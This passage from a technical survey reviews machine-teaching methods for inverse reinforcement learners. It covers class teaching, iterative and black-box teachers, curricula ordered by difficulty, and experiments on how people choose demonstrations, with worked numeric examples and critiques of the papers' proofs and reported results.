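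As in learner-aware teaching, the remedy is to change what the teacher does. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) penalises the teacher for actions that its student can't predict. Mammadov and colleagues object that this changes the task and requires a penalty of the right size. Their method learns a description of each situation that contains only what teacher and student can both see, and trains the teacher to act on that description. They report that, again in simulation, their students matched the teacher more closely and performed better than students trained with other methods.

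*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) studies the learner instead of the teacher. Its learner can't reproduce the expert's policy, so it looks for one that does well under every reward it considers possible. This wouldn't help the learner that has to avoid stars, because one possible reward gives pluses no value, and under that reward everything the learner can do is equally bad.

These results support the general idea behind learner-aware teaching, but they don't test Tschiatschek and colleagues' algorithms or the bound on teaching risk. In Mammadov and colleagues' method, for instance, the student adopts the teacher's policy without inferring a reward.

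### Learners for whom the same action works differently

The third mismatch is between the teacher's and the learner's models of what actions do. *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Lopes and Melo, 2019) examines when a teacher can use one set of demonstrations for a class of different learners. *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Melo and Lopes, 2021) revises and extends the analysis.

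The main example has two learners, A and B, and five states. From state 1, action b leads to state 3, which is worth 1 per step forever, and action a leads to state 2. From state 2, action b leads to state 5, which is worth 2 per step forever, and action a leads to state 4, which is worth nothing. The learners differ only in state 1, where action a always works for A but works for B only with probability p. If it fails, B stays in state 1 and can try again.

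With a discount factor of 0.9, A's return from state 1 is 16.2 if it takes a and 9 if it takes b. B should take a only if

$$p > \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}$$

which is 1/9 here. (The 2019 version gives a threshold of 0.139, because it leaves out one step of discounting on the way to state 3.) If p is 0.05, B's return from taking a is only 5.59, so B should take b.

The teaching set for A is therefore "a in state 1, b in state 2", and the set for B is "b in state 1, b in state 2". If B receives A's set, it infers that a is the better action under its own probabilities, and loses 3.41 each time it starts in state 1. If A receives B's set, it loses 7.2, and in both cases repeating the demonstrations would only reinforce the mistake.

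Even if B knew that action a always works for demonstrator A, it would still be unsure what to do. A's choice shows that state 5 is more than 1.11 times as good as state 3, but B should take a only if state 5 is more than 3.22 times as good. B is in effect acting in a different environment, and demonstrations from A's environment don't show whether state 5 is good enough for B to take a.

Learners with different discount factors can disagree in the same way. A learner identical to A except for a discount factor below 0.5 would take b, because state 5 is one step further away. Different reward features do not cause this disagreement if each learner's features can represent every possible reward, as Melo and Lopes assume from then on. Without that assumption, the problem of hidden features arises again.

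### When one set of demonstrations can serve everyone

The 2019 paper claims that one set of demonstrations can teach the whole class if and only if all the learners have the same optimal policy. The 2021 version keeps only the claim that a shared optimal policy is necessary, which is too strong. The claim it dropped, that a shared optimal policy is sufficient, is sound, apart from ties, if the teacher can show the right action in every state.

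One of the paper's own examples contradicts it. Two learners can each stay in a good state or leave it for a worse one. They differ only at a fork, where the action that takes one to the good state takes the other to the worse one. A single demonstration of staying in the good state teaches both that it is good, and each then takes its own correct action at the fork, even though their optimal policies differ. The proof misses this case because it assumes that learners are indifferent between actions in a state they haven't seen demonstrated.

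Teaching the class depends on whether the states where the learners should act alike provide all the evidence each learner needs. They do at the fork, but not in the five-state example, because the only other real choice is in state 2 and it provides no evidence about state 3. Leaving states out is also riskier with a class than with a single learner, since each learner fills the gaps using its own model of the world.

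When one set isn't enough, Melo and Lopes offer two algorithms. SplitTeach computes a teaching set for each learner, shows the whole class the part these sets share, and gives each learner the rest separately. JointTeach searches for a single set to show the whole class, aiming to minimize the total squared loss in value, but it may not find the best one.

They compared these methods in six simulated tasks. In one, the learners brush their teeth, but one of them can't hold the brush and the toothpaste at the same time. In another, they add two-digit numbers, and one tends to forget the carried digit. Effort is the number of state-action pairs shown, divided by the number of states:

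| Task | Effort: separate lessons | Effort: SplitTeach | Effort: JointTeach | Average loss: JointTeach | Average loss: everyone gets A's set or B's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brushing teeth | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 3.9 or 17.0 |
| Addition | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 or 3.2 |
| Random environments | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.1 or 4.4 |
| Different discount factors | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 or 3.6 |
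| Two routes to a goal | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.5 or 4.5 |
| Brushing teeth, three learners | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 5.2 or 11.0 |

Separate lessons and SplitTeach caused no loss in any task. Melo and Lopes write that SplitTeach saved no effort in the addition and discount tasks, which matches the table in the 2019 version but not the table in this version. In the discount task, A's set caused no measurable loss even though the learners' optimal policies differ. The impatient learner has a discount factor of 0.01, so rewards after the first step add almost nothing to the value it assigns a policy.

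All these methods require the teacher to know each learner's transition probabilities and discount factor exactly. Melo and Lopes concede that this may be unrealistic, especially when the learners are people, unless the teacher can interact with them.

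## Teaching in rounds

Melo and Lopes's remark about interaction suggests another way of teaching, in which the teacher gives one demonstration, checks what the learner has learned from it, and then picks the next. SCOT is designed for a learner that keeps every constraint it has been shown, but many learning programs keep only a current estimate of the weights and adjust it a little after each demonstration. How much such a learner gains from a demonstration depends on its current estimate, so the order of demonstrations matters and the teacher may have to repeat some of them.

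### Choosing the most useful step

The basic calculation comes from Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, who study learners that use gradient descent. After each example, the learner finds the gradient g, the direction in which changing its weights would increase its error on that example fastest. It then moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, to w_t − ηg, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. If the target is w*, the squared distance that remains is

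$$\lVert w_{t+1} - w^* \rVert^2 = \lVert w_t - w^* \rVert^2 + \eta^2 \lVert g \rVert^2 - 2\eta\, (w_t - w^*) \cdot g$$

The teacher works this out for every available example and shows the one that leaves the smallest distance. Liu and colleagues call ‖g‖² the example's difficulty, because a learner that is badly wrong about an example has a large gradient. They call the last product the example's usefulness, because it is high when the step points towards the target. The teacher prefers examples that are useful but easy, and difficulty matters more when the learning rate is high.

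Suppose a learner must work out from the total prices of baskets that apples cost 2 per kilo and pears cost 1. It starts with both prices at zero and has a learning rate of 0.5. Its error is half the squared difference between its predicted total and the real one. The squared distance from its starting prices to the true ones is 2² + 1² = 5. For a basket with a kilo of each, the learner predicts 0 instead of 3, so the gradient is (−3, −3). After the update, the squared distance is 5 + 0.25 × 18 − 9 = 0.5.

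| Basket | Price | Squared distance if shown first | Squared distance if shown after the mixed basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg of apples | 2 | 2.00 | 0.31 |
| 1 kg of pears | 1 | 4.25 | 0.31 |
| 1 kg of each | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The mixed basket is the best first example, but showing it again would teach the learner nothing. The learner now estimates that both fruits cost 1.50, so it already predicts the right total.

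A learner that discards inconsistent prices would need only two baskets, one of each fruit. After seeing those two once, the step-by-step learner is still 1.1 away from the correct prices, and it needs 16 baskets, alternating between the two, to come within 0.01. The teacher who picks the best of the three baskets each time needs 14. But a teacher who can make up any basket needs only one. After seeing that 1.26 kilos of apples and 0.63 kilos of pears cost 3.16, the learner reaches the correct prices, apart from rounding. The teacher can choose this basket because they know the learner's starting point and learning rate. A learner that only discards inconsistent prices would still have infinitely many possibilities left after seeing it.

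Liu and colleagues define the iterative teaching dimension as the smallest number of examples with which a given learning algorithm reaches the target efficiently. Two algorithms that consider the same models can have different iterative teaching dimensions because they take different steps. Finding the best sequence is impractical, since a pool of 100 examples allows 10²⁰ sequences of ten. The teacher therefore picks the best next example each time, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this greedy approach isn't necessarily optimal.

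The greedy teacher is provably never slower than random examples if, of two learners each given their best example, the one that started closer to the target always ends at least as close as the other. Squared error meets this condition when the teacher can use any example up to a certain size. If the examples also allow steps in enough directions, the learner's distance from the target shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round, so the number of examples needed grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the distance the teacher will accept.

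In experiments with simple classifiers and regression, learners converged faster with the teacher's examples than with random ones. They also converged faster than learners that received the same examples in random order, so the order itself helped. The teacher tended to choose easy examples first and harder ones later.

### A reward learner that updates after each demonstration

Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to rewards. Their learner uses maximum causal entropy IRL, which assumes that an agent takes better actions more often but takes every action sometimes:

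$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$$

Here Q(s, a) is the reward for the present step plus the discounted average V of the next state. After each demonstration, the learner compares the demonstration's discounted feature counts with those of its own policy from the same start. It then moves its weights by the difference:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,(\mu_{\text{demonstration}} - \mu_{\text{learner}})$$

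On the earlier map, the shaded road has a discounted count of 4.10 shaded squares, and the open road has a discounted count of 2.71 open squares. A learner with both weights at zero takes each road half the time, so its average counts are 2.05 shaded and 1.36 open. The teacher then walks the shaded road. With a learning rate of 0.1, the learner's weight on shaded squares rises to 0.20 and its weight on open squares falls to −0.14, so it now takes the shaded road 77% of the time. A second identical walk would change the weights less than half as much, because the learner's behaviour is already closer to the teacher's.

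Larger weights make this learner choose the better road more reliably, although the size of the weights made no difference to a learner that always plans optimally.

The omniscient teacher, as Kamalaruban and colleagues call it, knows the learner's current weights, learning rate and update rule. It first finds target weights for which the learner's slightly random policy would earn almost as much as the teacher's own. In each round, it predicts how every possible demonstration would change the learner's weights and shows the one that would bring them closest to the target. The calculation is the same as in the fruit example, except that the difference in feature counts replaces the gradient.

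### How much the convergence result promises

Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that this teacher can reduce the loss of return to ε with a number of demonstrations that grows only with log(1/ε). Their theorem has three main assumptions:

- small changes in the learner's weights make only small changes to its reward function;
- some weights the learner can adopt lose at most ε/2 of return, and the teacher knows them;
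- in every round, some demonstration moves the weights almost exactly towards the target.

In the proof, the number of rounds is

$$T = \frac{\ln(2d_1/\varepsilon')}{\ln\big(1/(1-\beta)\big)}$$

where d₁ is the starting distance, ε′ is how close the weights have to get for the loss to be at most ε, and β is the smallest fraction of the remaining distance that any round covers.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, there are eight features, rewards lie between −10 and 10, and the allowed loss is 1. The theorem then requires the weights to come within about 10⁻⁹ of the target. Starting from a distance of 10, this takes about 34 demonstrations if each one halves the remaining distance, and about 2,350 if each reduces it by 1%. Lowering the allowed loss to 0.1 adds only about 7 demonstrations in the first case and 460 in the second. "Exponential" convergence means that the number of demonstrations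 grows slowly as the allowed loss shrinks, but that number can still be large.

The third assumption is very demanding. With the same figures and β at one half, any part of a step that doesn't point at the target must be smaller than 10⁻¹⁹. A teacher who can only show optimal walks in a given environment has a limited set of feature counts to choose from, and will rarely find one that fits so exactly. The theorem therefore explains why greedy teaching can be fast, but is little help in estimating how many demonstrations a real task needs.

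T is an upper limit for one teaching method with one kind of learner. It doesn't establish the smallest possible number of demonstrations, because another sequence might be shorter. It also can't be compared with the size of SCOT's set, because a learner that takes small steps may still be far from the target after seeing that set once.

### A teacher who sees only behaviour

A teacher rarely has access to a learner's weights. Kamalaruban and colleagues therefore propose a second teacher, the black-box teacher, who doesn't know the learner's update rule and sees only what it does. Every B rounds, this teacher asks the learner to perform the task k times from every possible start, and estimates its feature counts from these tests. The next demonstration is the one that solves

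$$\max_{s,\,\xi} \; \big|\, w^* \cdot (\hat\mu_{\text{learner},s} - \mu_{\xi}) \,\big|$$

where ξ is an optimal walk from start s, and the hat marks an estimate. In other words, the teacher finds where the learner's return differs most from that of the demonstration. The teacher needs the true reward to do this, and the method has no convergence guarantee.

They tested both teachers in a simple driving simulator with 40 roads, each two lanes wide and ten cells long. The roads came in eight types, five of each, with hazards such as stones, grass, cars and pedestrians. The penalty was 10 for hitting a pedestrian, 5 for hitting a car and 0.5 for driving on grass. The learner had already trained on four types of road, so it could avoid cars and stones. It still had to learn to avoid grass, keep its distance from pedestrians and stay out of a lane reserved for shared cars.

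On average over ten runs, the learner's weights approached the target fastest with the omniscient teacher. The black-box teacher was slower but still much faster than random demonstrations. On roads with the reserved lane, the black-box teacher reduced the loss of return more than the omniscient teacher did, because it chose demonstrations where the loss was greatest instead of trying to match particular weights. Kamalaruban and colleagues present these results as learning curves and do not state how many demonstrations each teacher saved.

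The black-box teacher also required a lot of testing. With B = 5 and k = 5, the learner had to drive five times on each of 40 roads for every five demonstrations. Those 200 drives come to 40 per demonstration, which may be acceptable for a program but not for a human student.

In a second experiment, using the reserved lane gave a reward of 1 if no police were present and −5 if they were. A learner whose reward was a weighted sum of the features couldn't represent this rule. The black-box teacher kept returning to the roads where the rule applied because the learner's loss there stayed high. Over all the roads, the learner ended up doing worse than with random demonstrations. When the learner could also use squared terms, it again learned clearly faster from the black-box teacher than from random demonstrations. A teacher who always works on the largest remaining error needs some way to notice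 when the learner can't correct it.

### Ordering demonstrations by difficulty

Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, developed a teacher that needs neither the reward function nor the learner's update rule, only the policies of teacher and learner. They define the difficulty of a walk ξ for an agent with policy π as one divided by the probability that the agent would take all the actions in it:

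$$\Psi_\pi(\xi) = \frac{1}{\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The teacher shows the walk with the highest ratio of difficulty for the learner to difficulty for the teacher. Suppose the teacher would follow one walk with probability 0.9 and the learner would follow it with probability 0.3. For a second walk, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. The second walk is harder for the learner, but its ratio is 2 and the first walk's is 3, so the teacher shows the first. The ratio favours walks that are likely for the teacher but unlikely for the learner.

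This rule is closely related to Liu and colleagues' formula. For a maximum-entropy learner with a linear reward, in an environment without chance, Yengera and colleagues show that

$$\log \frac{\Psi_{\text{learner}}(\xi)}{\Psi_{\text{teacher}}(\xi)} = (w_t - w^*) \cdot g \;+\; \text{constant}$$

The right-hand side is the usefulness of the demonstration, so a teacher can find the most useful step by comparing two policies, without knowing either set of weights. The proof treats the constant as the same for every walk, but the constant depends on the starting state, and the formula behind it is exact only without discounting. The rule is therefore approximate when the teacher chooses between starting states. It also ignores the other term in the distance formula, ‖g‖², which is reasonable if the learning rate is low.

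Yengera and colleagues also claim that their teacher brings the learner within a distance ε of the target in a number of rounds that grows with log(1/ε), as the omniscient teacher does. But the conditions in their proof leave the learner almost nothing to learn. Let z be the learner's greatest distance from the target during teaching, L the largest possible length of a demonstration's feature counts, β again the smallest fraction of the distance covered in a round, and Δ the largest deviation of a demonstration's counts from the ideal direction. The proof's definitions and its condition on the learning rate together imply

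$$\beta z \;\le\; \eta_{\max} L \;\le\; \eta_{\max}(L + \Delta) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon^2 \beta^2}{4} \quad\Rightarrow\quad z \le \frac{\varepsilon^2 \beta}{4}$$

For ε = 0.1, the learner would have to start within 0.0025 of the target, already much closer than the 0.1 it is supposed to reach. The proof doesn't establish quick convergence for a learner that starts further away, though the method may well converge quickly.

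The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental. Yengera and colleagues tested it in a version of the driving simulator, with a learner that could represent the rule about police. Over ten runs, the learner's return rose faster with their teacher than with random demonstrations or the omniscient teacher, and about as fast as with the black-box teacher. The omniscient teacher did badly in one setting, probably because steering the learner towards one set of weights isn't a good strategy when the reward is non-linear.

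SCOT, one of the baselines, gave its whole set first and then continued with random demonstrations, and the learner did consistently worse than with the difficulty ratio. The learner in the simulator could forget, and a fixed set can't respond to that, so the result doesn't mean that SCOT chose the wrong set. In one run, the learner's driving on crowded roads, which it had mastered earlier, became worse while it practised on other roads, so the new teacher went back to crowded roads.

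In one version, the teacher examined the learner's policy only once every 40 rounds, and the learner still did about as well as it did with constant observation.

### Ordering demonstrations without feedback

Some teachers, such as textbook writers, can't observe the learner at all. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Troussard, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2020) gives such a teacher a fixed pool of demonstrations and lets the teacher choose only their order. The teacher knows the true reward weights and starts with the demonstrations that earn the most reward, or with those that are most probable under the true reward.

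They tested this on three 20×20 grids, with 100 walks each, and on a puzzle called the Towers of Hanoi, with 81 demonstrations. The learner saw every demonstration exactly once. They repeated each test about 200 times with different initial weights and measured the final distance between the learner's feature counts and the teacher's:

| Task | Random order | Highest reward first | Most probable first |
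|---|---|---|---|
| Grid 1 | 0.053 | 0.029 | 0.030 |
| Grid 2 | 0.044 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Grid 3 | 0.047 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| Towers of Hanoi | 0.052 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

On the grids, a better order roughly halved the error, even though all the learners received the same evidence. The order would have made no difference to the final result for a learner that keeps every constraint. The size of the effect on the grids depends partly on the learner's step size, which falls from 1 in the first round to 1/100 in the hundredth, so early walks influence the learner far more than late ones.

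Troussard and colleagues also let the learner decide which demonstrations to use and when. It had access to the whole pool and began with the walks that best fitted its current reward, then gradually admitted less expected ones. In the best setting, its final error was between 0.021 and 0.028, about the same as with the teacher's order on the grids and lower on the puzzle. A learner that can choose for itself may therefore gain little from a teacher who can't observe it, but the two methods aren't strictly comparable because this learner could use a demonstration more than once.

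The self-organised learner starts with demonstrations it finds easy, whereas Yengera and colleagues look for ones the learner finds hard. Liu and colleagues' distance formula shows how both can work. It multiplies difficulty by η² and usefulness by 2η, where η is the step size, so when steps are large, a surprising demonstration can make the learner overshoot the target. Troussard and colleagues' learner begins with a step size of 1, so it benefits from avoiding surprising demonstrations at first. The analysis behind the difficulty ratio assumes steps small enough that overshooting isn't a concern.

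### Inferring an unknown learner from a few observations

A little feedback can help a lot when the teacher is wrong about the learner. *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (Zayanov, Melo and Lopes, 2023) describes a result from *Interactive Optimal Teaching with Unknown Learners* (Melo, Guerra and Lopes, 2018) about a learner that estimates an average from the numbers it is shown. A teacher who knows how the learner works needs only one example, but one who is mistaken about the learner and can't ask it anything can only move its estimate gradually toward the right value. Teaching becomes much faster if the teacher can ask for the learner's current estimate, even when the answers contain random errors.

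For example, suppose the target is 10 and the learner starts with an estimate of 0, which it averages with the examples it sees. The teacher thinks the learner gives this initial estimate the weight of one example, so it shows 20, expecting an average of 10. The learner actually gives that estimate the weight of three examples, so its new estimate is 20/4 = 5. If the teacher then keeps showing 10, the estimate is 8.6 after ten more examples and 9.8 after a hundred. If the teacher instead asks the learner for its estimate and hears "5", the teacher can work out the real weight and show 30, which brings the average to exactly 10.

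With rewards, the teacher has to infer the learner's state from behaviour. Zayanov and colleagues allow the teacher to see just one walk by the learner per round, instead of many from every start. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* had already limited a teacher's questions in this way for simpler prediction tasks, as Zayanov and colleagues note. Each round of their method has three parts:

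1. The teacher chooses where the learner should start its walk. It adapts the risk-based strategy that Brown and Niekum tested for active IRL, and picks the start where its current picture of the learner could be most seriously wrong.
2. The teacher watches the walk and uses IRL to infer the learner's present reward, starting from the previous round's estimate.
3. The teacher calculates the difficulty ratio from this estimate and gives the demonstration with the highest ratio.

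The learner changes after every demonstration, so its old walks are no longer reliable evidence of its current reward function. When choosing a start, the teacher multiplies the weight of each old walk by 0.4 every round, which leaves about 6% of the original weight after three rounds.

Zayanov and colleagues ran 16 tests in the driving simulator, with this reward again a weighted sum of features. They report the average number of rounds each teacher needed to reduce the learner's loss of return to a given level:

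| Teacher | Loss of 2 | Loss of 1 | Loss of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random demonstrations | 16 | 36 | 96 |
| Infers the reward, random test starts | 13 | 25 | 49 |
| Infers the reward, treats all old walks as current | 31 | 54 | 102 |
| Full method | 8 | 19 | 46 |
| Knows the learner's policy exactly | 5 | 11 | 27 |

The full method needed about half as many demonstrations as random teaching. The teacher who knew the policy exactly used the same difficulty ratio and needed less than a third as many as random teaching, so imperfect knowledge of the learner added 19 demonstrations at the strictest level. Choosing the test starts carefully helped at first but saved only three rounds out of 49 overall. The teacher who treated old walks as current trusted an outdated picture of the learner and did worse than one who chose at random.

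The learner in these tests was a program that copied actions by scoring their immediate features. It didn't infer a reward, although the teacher modelled it as an agent that plans for one. The method still worked, which suggests that the teacher's model of the learner needn't be exactly right, at least in a simulator where each road is only ten steps long.

Whether the teacher saves effort overall depends on how demanding the learner's test drives are. To reach a loss of 0.5, the full method used 92 drives (46 demonstrations and 46 tests), while random demonstrations without tests used 96. To reach a loss of 1, the full method used 38 and random demonstrations used 36. Both used 16 to reach a loss of 2. The method is therefore worthwhile when demonstrations are much harder to obtain than tests, as when an expert surgeon's time is scarcer than a student's.

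## What human teachers show, compared with optimal sets

The teachers in the previous sections were mostly programs. Several experiments have measured how close people come to the teaching sets these programs compute. Some deal with demonstrations of behaviour, and others with simpler yes-or-no rules, for which the smallest teaching set is easier to work out.

### Choosing where a walk begins

Cakmak and Lopes recruited 80 people online to teach a robot one of the four navigation tasks they had used to test their volume-removal algorithm. The participants read that the robot was going on a mission to a foreign planet. On the way to the star, crossing dark ground used as much battery as crossing light ground in Task 1, and ten times as much in Task 2. In Tasks 3 and 4, the robot could also go to a diamond, which held as much treasure as the star in Task 3 and twice as much in Task 4.

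When a participant clicked on a square, the program drew the optimal path from there, which the participant could submit as a demonstration. Participants chose a single path in Tasks 1 and 2. In Tasks 3 and 4 they could give more than one, but were asked to give as few as possible. Everyone earned $0.25 and could win $4 for training the best learner with the fewest examples.

Half the participants read only that they should try to choose the most informative paths. The other half read general advice that was the same for all four tasks. According to this advice, the best paths let the robot see every type of terrain and show what to do where several routes are reasonable, and a path is less informative if the alternatives are obviously bad.

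There were ten people in each group. In the table, uncertainty is the share of randomly sampled weights that still fit the demonstrations:

| Task | Optimal teachers, no advice | Optimal teachers, advice | Uncertainty, no advice | Uncertainty, advice | Uncertainty, optimal set | p-value for the effect of advice on uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
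| 2 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.0006 | below 0.05 |
| 3 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.027 | 0.06 |

Altogether, 5 of the 40 people without advice taught optimally, compared with 17 of the 40 with advice. Cakmak and Lopes don't test this difference, but if the advice had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. They write that the advice's effect on uncertainty was significant only in Task 3, but their table shows it was significant only in Task 2. The test statistics in the table agree with its p-values, so the task number in the text is probably wrong.

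The Task 2 average of 0.30 for people with advice combines two different results. Four of them chose the optimal start, which left almost no uncertainty, so the other six must have left about 0.50 on average, hardly better than the 0.54 for people without advice. Cakmak and Lopes point out, though, that three of those six chose starts from which the robot had to pass the important junction, and they consider those demonstrations relatively informative.

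Some participants assumed that the longest path would teach the most. Others started very close to the goal, tried to include obstacles, or gave too few demonstrations. The few who taught optimally without advice seem to have had some insight into the problem. One described trying "to involve as many crossroads as possible".

Because the program drew the path, the study measures only how well people choose a starting point. It can't show whether they would have followed the optimal policy themselves or deliberately left the best route to teach something about the reward. People who had to steer the robot might have taught worse because of mistakes, or better because they could convey more through the path they chose.

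The study also doesn't report how well a robot would behave after learning from these people, and the remaining uncertainty doesn't reliably predict this. It doesn't compare people with random choice either, so we don't know whether the untutored teachers did better than chance.

### Clear cases first

People's choices are easier to interpret when the best teaching set is obvious. In *How Do Humans Teach* (2011), Khan, Zhu and Mutlu used a threshold like the one in the row of numbers. They recruited 31 people on a university campus and asked them to teach a humanoid robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand.

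Each participant first placed photographs of objects along a ruler, from least to most graspable, and wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each. They then left the room briefly, supposedly so that the robot could examine the cards without seeing the labels. Afterwards, they taught the robot by holding up one card at a time and describing the object. They were asked to use as few cards as they felt necessary. The participants didn't know that the robot learned nothing and only followed movement with its gaze.

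Two cards are enough to teach the threshold: the least graspable object labelled "graspable" and the most graspable one labelled "not graspable". Nobody started with either of these or any other card near the boundary. Twenty people started with the object they considered most graspable, six with the least graspable one, and five with something else. The teachers used about eight cards on average. When Khan and colleagues asked why they hadn't started near the boundary, most said they wanted to begin with clear examples.

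Fourteen participants started with extreme objects of both kinds and then moved towards the boundary. Another fourteen worked roughly from one end of the ruler to the other, and three showed only graspable objects. All three were in the group that could use ordinary language, while the other group could say only "graspable" or "not graspable". Khan and colleagues report this difference as significant (p = 0.04), but an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives a p-value of about 0.23.

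They also give a reason why starting with extremes can be rational. A toothbrush and a building differ in many ways besides graspability, and a learner might focus on the wrong one. In their model, each object has d properties with values between 0 and 1. Only the first property matters, and its threshold is at ½. The learner considers one property at a time and picks at random from all the thresholds that fit the examples so far.

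Suppose the teacher shows a positive example with value a on the first property and a negative example with value b. Any threshold between b and a on that property still fits. On every irrelevant property, the two objects also have different values by chance, so the thresholds between those values fit too. Let c be the total width of these misleading ranges. Khan and colleagues prove that the learner's expected error is lowest when

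$$a = \frac{\sqrt{c^2 + 2c} - c + 1}{2}, \qquad b = 1 - a$$

If there are no irrelevant properties, c is 0 and both examples belong at the boundary, as in the classical theory. With ten properties, c averages 3, so the best examples are at 0.94 and 0.06. A pair right at the boundary would leave almost no thresholds on the correct property, so the learner would almost certainly pick an irrelevant one and be wrong half the time. A wide pair makes the learner more likely to pick the correct property. The advantage is small at first, since the formula gives an expected error of about 44% for the wide pair and 50% for the boundary pair.

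As the teacher adds examples, an irrelevant property becomes less likely to fit them all. With ten properties and equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the typical best position for the next positive example moves from 0.94 in the first pair to 0.82, 0.70 and 0.61 in the next three pairs. Participants who started with both extremes approached the boundary in a similar way.

This explanation fits those fourteen people but not the fourteen who worked along the ruler. It also requires people to expect the robot to consider many properties, even though the experiment laid the objects out along just one. Khan and colleagues suggest that people might have expected this subconsciously. Their model predicts that people will start at the boundary when the objects have no irrelevant properties, but Khan and colleagues left testing this to future work.

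### Explaining the best strategy

In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (2010), Cakmak and Thomaz tested whether people choose poor examples only because they don't know the best strategy, in which case explaining it should solve the problem. They used a robot called Simon that learned from pairs of coloured paper shapes. In the first experiment, 24 people taught Simon that a "house" is a pink triangle of any size on top of a square of any size or colour.

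Five examples are enough to identify this rule. The first is any house, and the second is another house that differs from the first in all three irrelevant features. The other three are not houses, and each differs from a house in just one relevant feature. Only six people gave enough examples to identify the rule exactly, and they needed 10.7 examples on average. Most positive examples were useful, but only about a third of the negative ones were as informative as possible, because many changed several relevant features at once or repeated what Simon already knew.

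In a second experiment, 20 people taught a simulated version of Simon, first without instructions and then with one of two prompts. Ten were told to use as few examples and questions as possible. This hardly changed the mix of good and bad examples, and some people stopped too soon. The other ten received the optimal strategy step by step. Simon learned faster from them, but only one person taught the rule in five examples. Seven gave good positive examples, but many had trouble with the negative ones. They changed a single relevant feature, as instructed, but then gave it another wrong value instead of moving on to the next feature.

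In *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) repeated the comparison with more people and different rules. In the largest of four experiments, 160 people taught a program to recognise types of cartoon face, such as an angry face with a particular shape of mouth and eyebrows. One of the 80 people without guidance taught optimally, compared with 17 of the 80 who received step-by-step instructions. After as many examples as an optimal teacher would need, the program classified 39% of faces correctly when taught by people without guidance and 82% when taught by people with it.

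Even with instructions, most people didn't teach optimally. Yet 57 of the 80 reported no difficulty following the instructions, so many of them made mistakes without noticing. Others found it hard to remember which features they had already changed. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest an interface that stores earlier examples, or a learner that asks for the negative examples.

In another experiment, people taught a program to distinguish polar bears from other animals. Some were advised to include animals that are easy to confuse with polar bears. Many of them chose animals in the snow, which helped because the program classified pictures only by their colours. But they also often chose a particular panda, which looks like a polar bear to a person but didn't have similar colours. Although the participants knew that the program used only colour, they still relied on other features.

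These experiments used rules rather than rewards, and may underestimate what people can do in other settings. Cakmak and Thomaz describe an earlier study by Shafto and Goodman in which people taught rectangles with a fixed number of examples. The teachers' choices agreed closely with a model of helpful teaching. People may therefore be better at placing a given number of examples than at deciding which kinds to give and when to stop.

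### Showing and doing

People who demonstrate behaviour can also communicate through the path they take. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper first presented at a conference in 2016, compared people who were teaching a task with people who were only doing it. In their model, a teacher imagines an observer who treats the walk as ordinary good behaviour, and chooses each walk with probability

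$$P(\text{walk} \mid R) \;\propto\; P_{\text{observer}}(R \mid \text{walk})^{\alpha}$$

where R is the true reward and α sets how strongly the teacher prefers the clearest walks. Suppose one walk would leave the observer 80% sure of the right reward and another 60% sure. With α = 1, a teacher choosing between the two would pick the first 57% of the time, and with α = 5 this rises to 81%. The formula doesn't include the cost of a walk, but the model limits how long a walk can be and how unlikely it can be as ordinary behaviour.

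In the first experiment, 60 people moved across a grid that had three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The others earned a bonus based on how well a partner who didn't know the goal did after seeing their moves. For some goals, two routes were equally short, but one also looked at first like a route to a different goal. The model predicts that teachers will prefer the less ambiguous route.

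Ho and colleagues counted how often people chose the clearer route to two of the goals, with three trials for each goal. People who were teaching chose it 1.82 times out of three on average, compared with 1.05 for people who were only doing the task. This is a clear effect, considering that anyone who watched to the end would have seen the goal anyway. On the way to the third goal, teachers also changed direction more often, which the model didn't predict. They may have done this to show that they were heading straight for that goal.

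The second experiment used a grid of safe and harmful coloured tiles, and Milli and Dragan later tested literal and pedagogic robots on its data. All 60 participants knew which colours were safe. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes to the goal. The teachers crossed a greater variety of safe colours and stayed on coloured tiles even when they could have used white ones, which were always safe. They also revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others, often by moving back and forth between two safe colours.

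Despite the extra walking, the total points earned didn't differ significantly between the groups. In the conference's peer reviews of an earlier draft, NIPS's *Showing versus doing* (2016), a reviewer observed that longer paths over safe tiles earn the same return as short ones. In effect, people were choosing an informative path from many equally good ones. SCOT can do the same when the optimal policy has ties, so a teacher limited to optimal behaviour might have been able to do everything these teachers did. The experiment didn't measure how much reward people would give up to teach.

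Repeated visits to a tile add nothing for a learner that only discards inconsistent weights, since the first visit already shows that the tile is no worse than white. But they help a learner that allows for occasional mistakes, because a teacher might step on a bad tile once by accident but is unlikely to do it five times.

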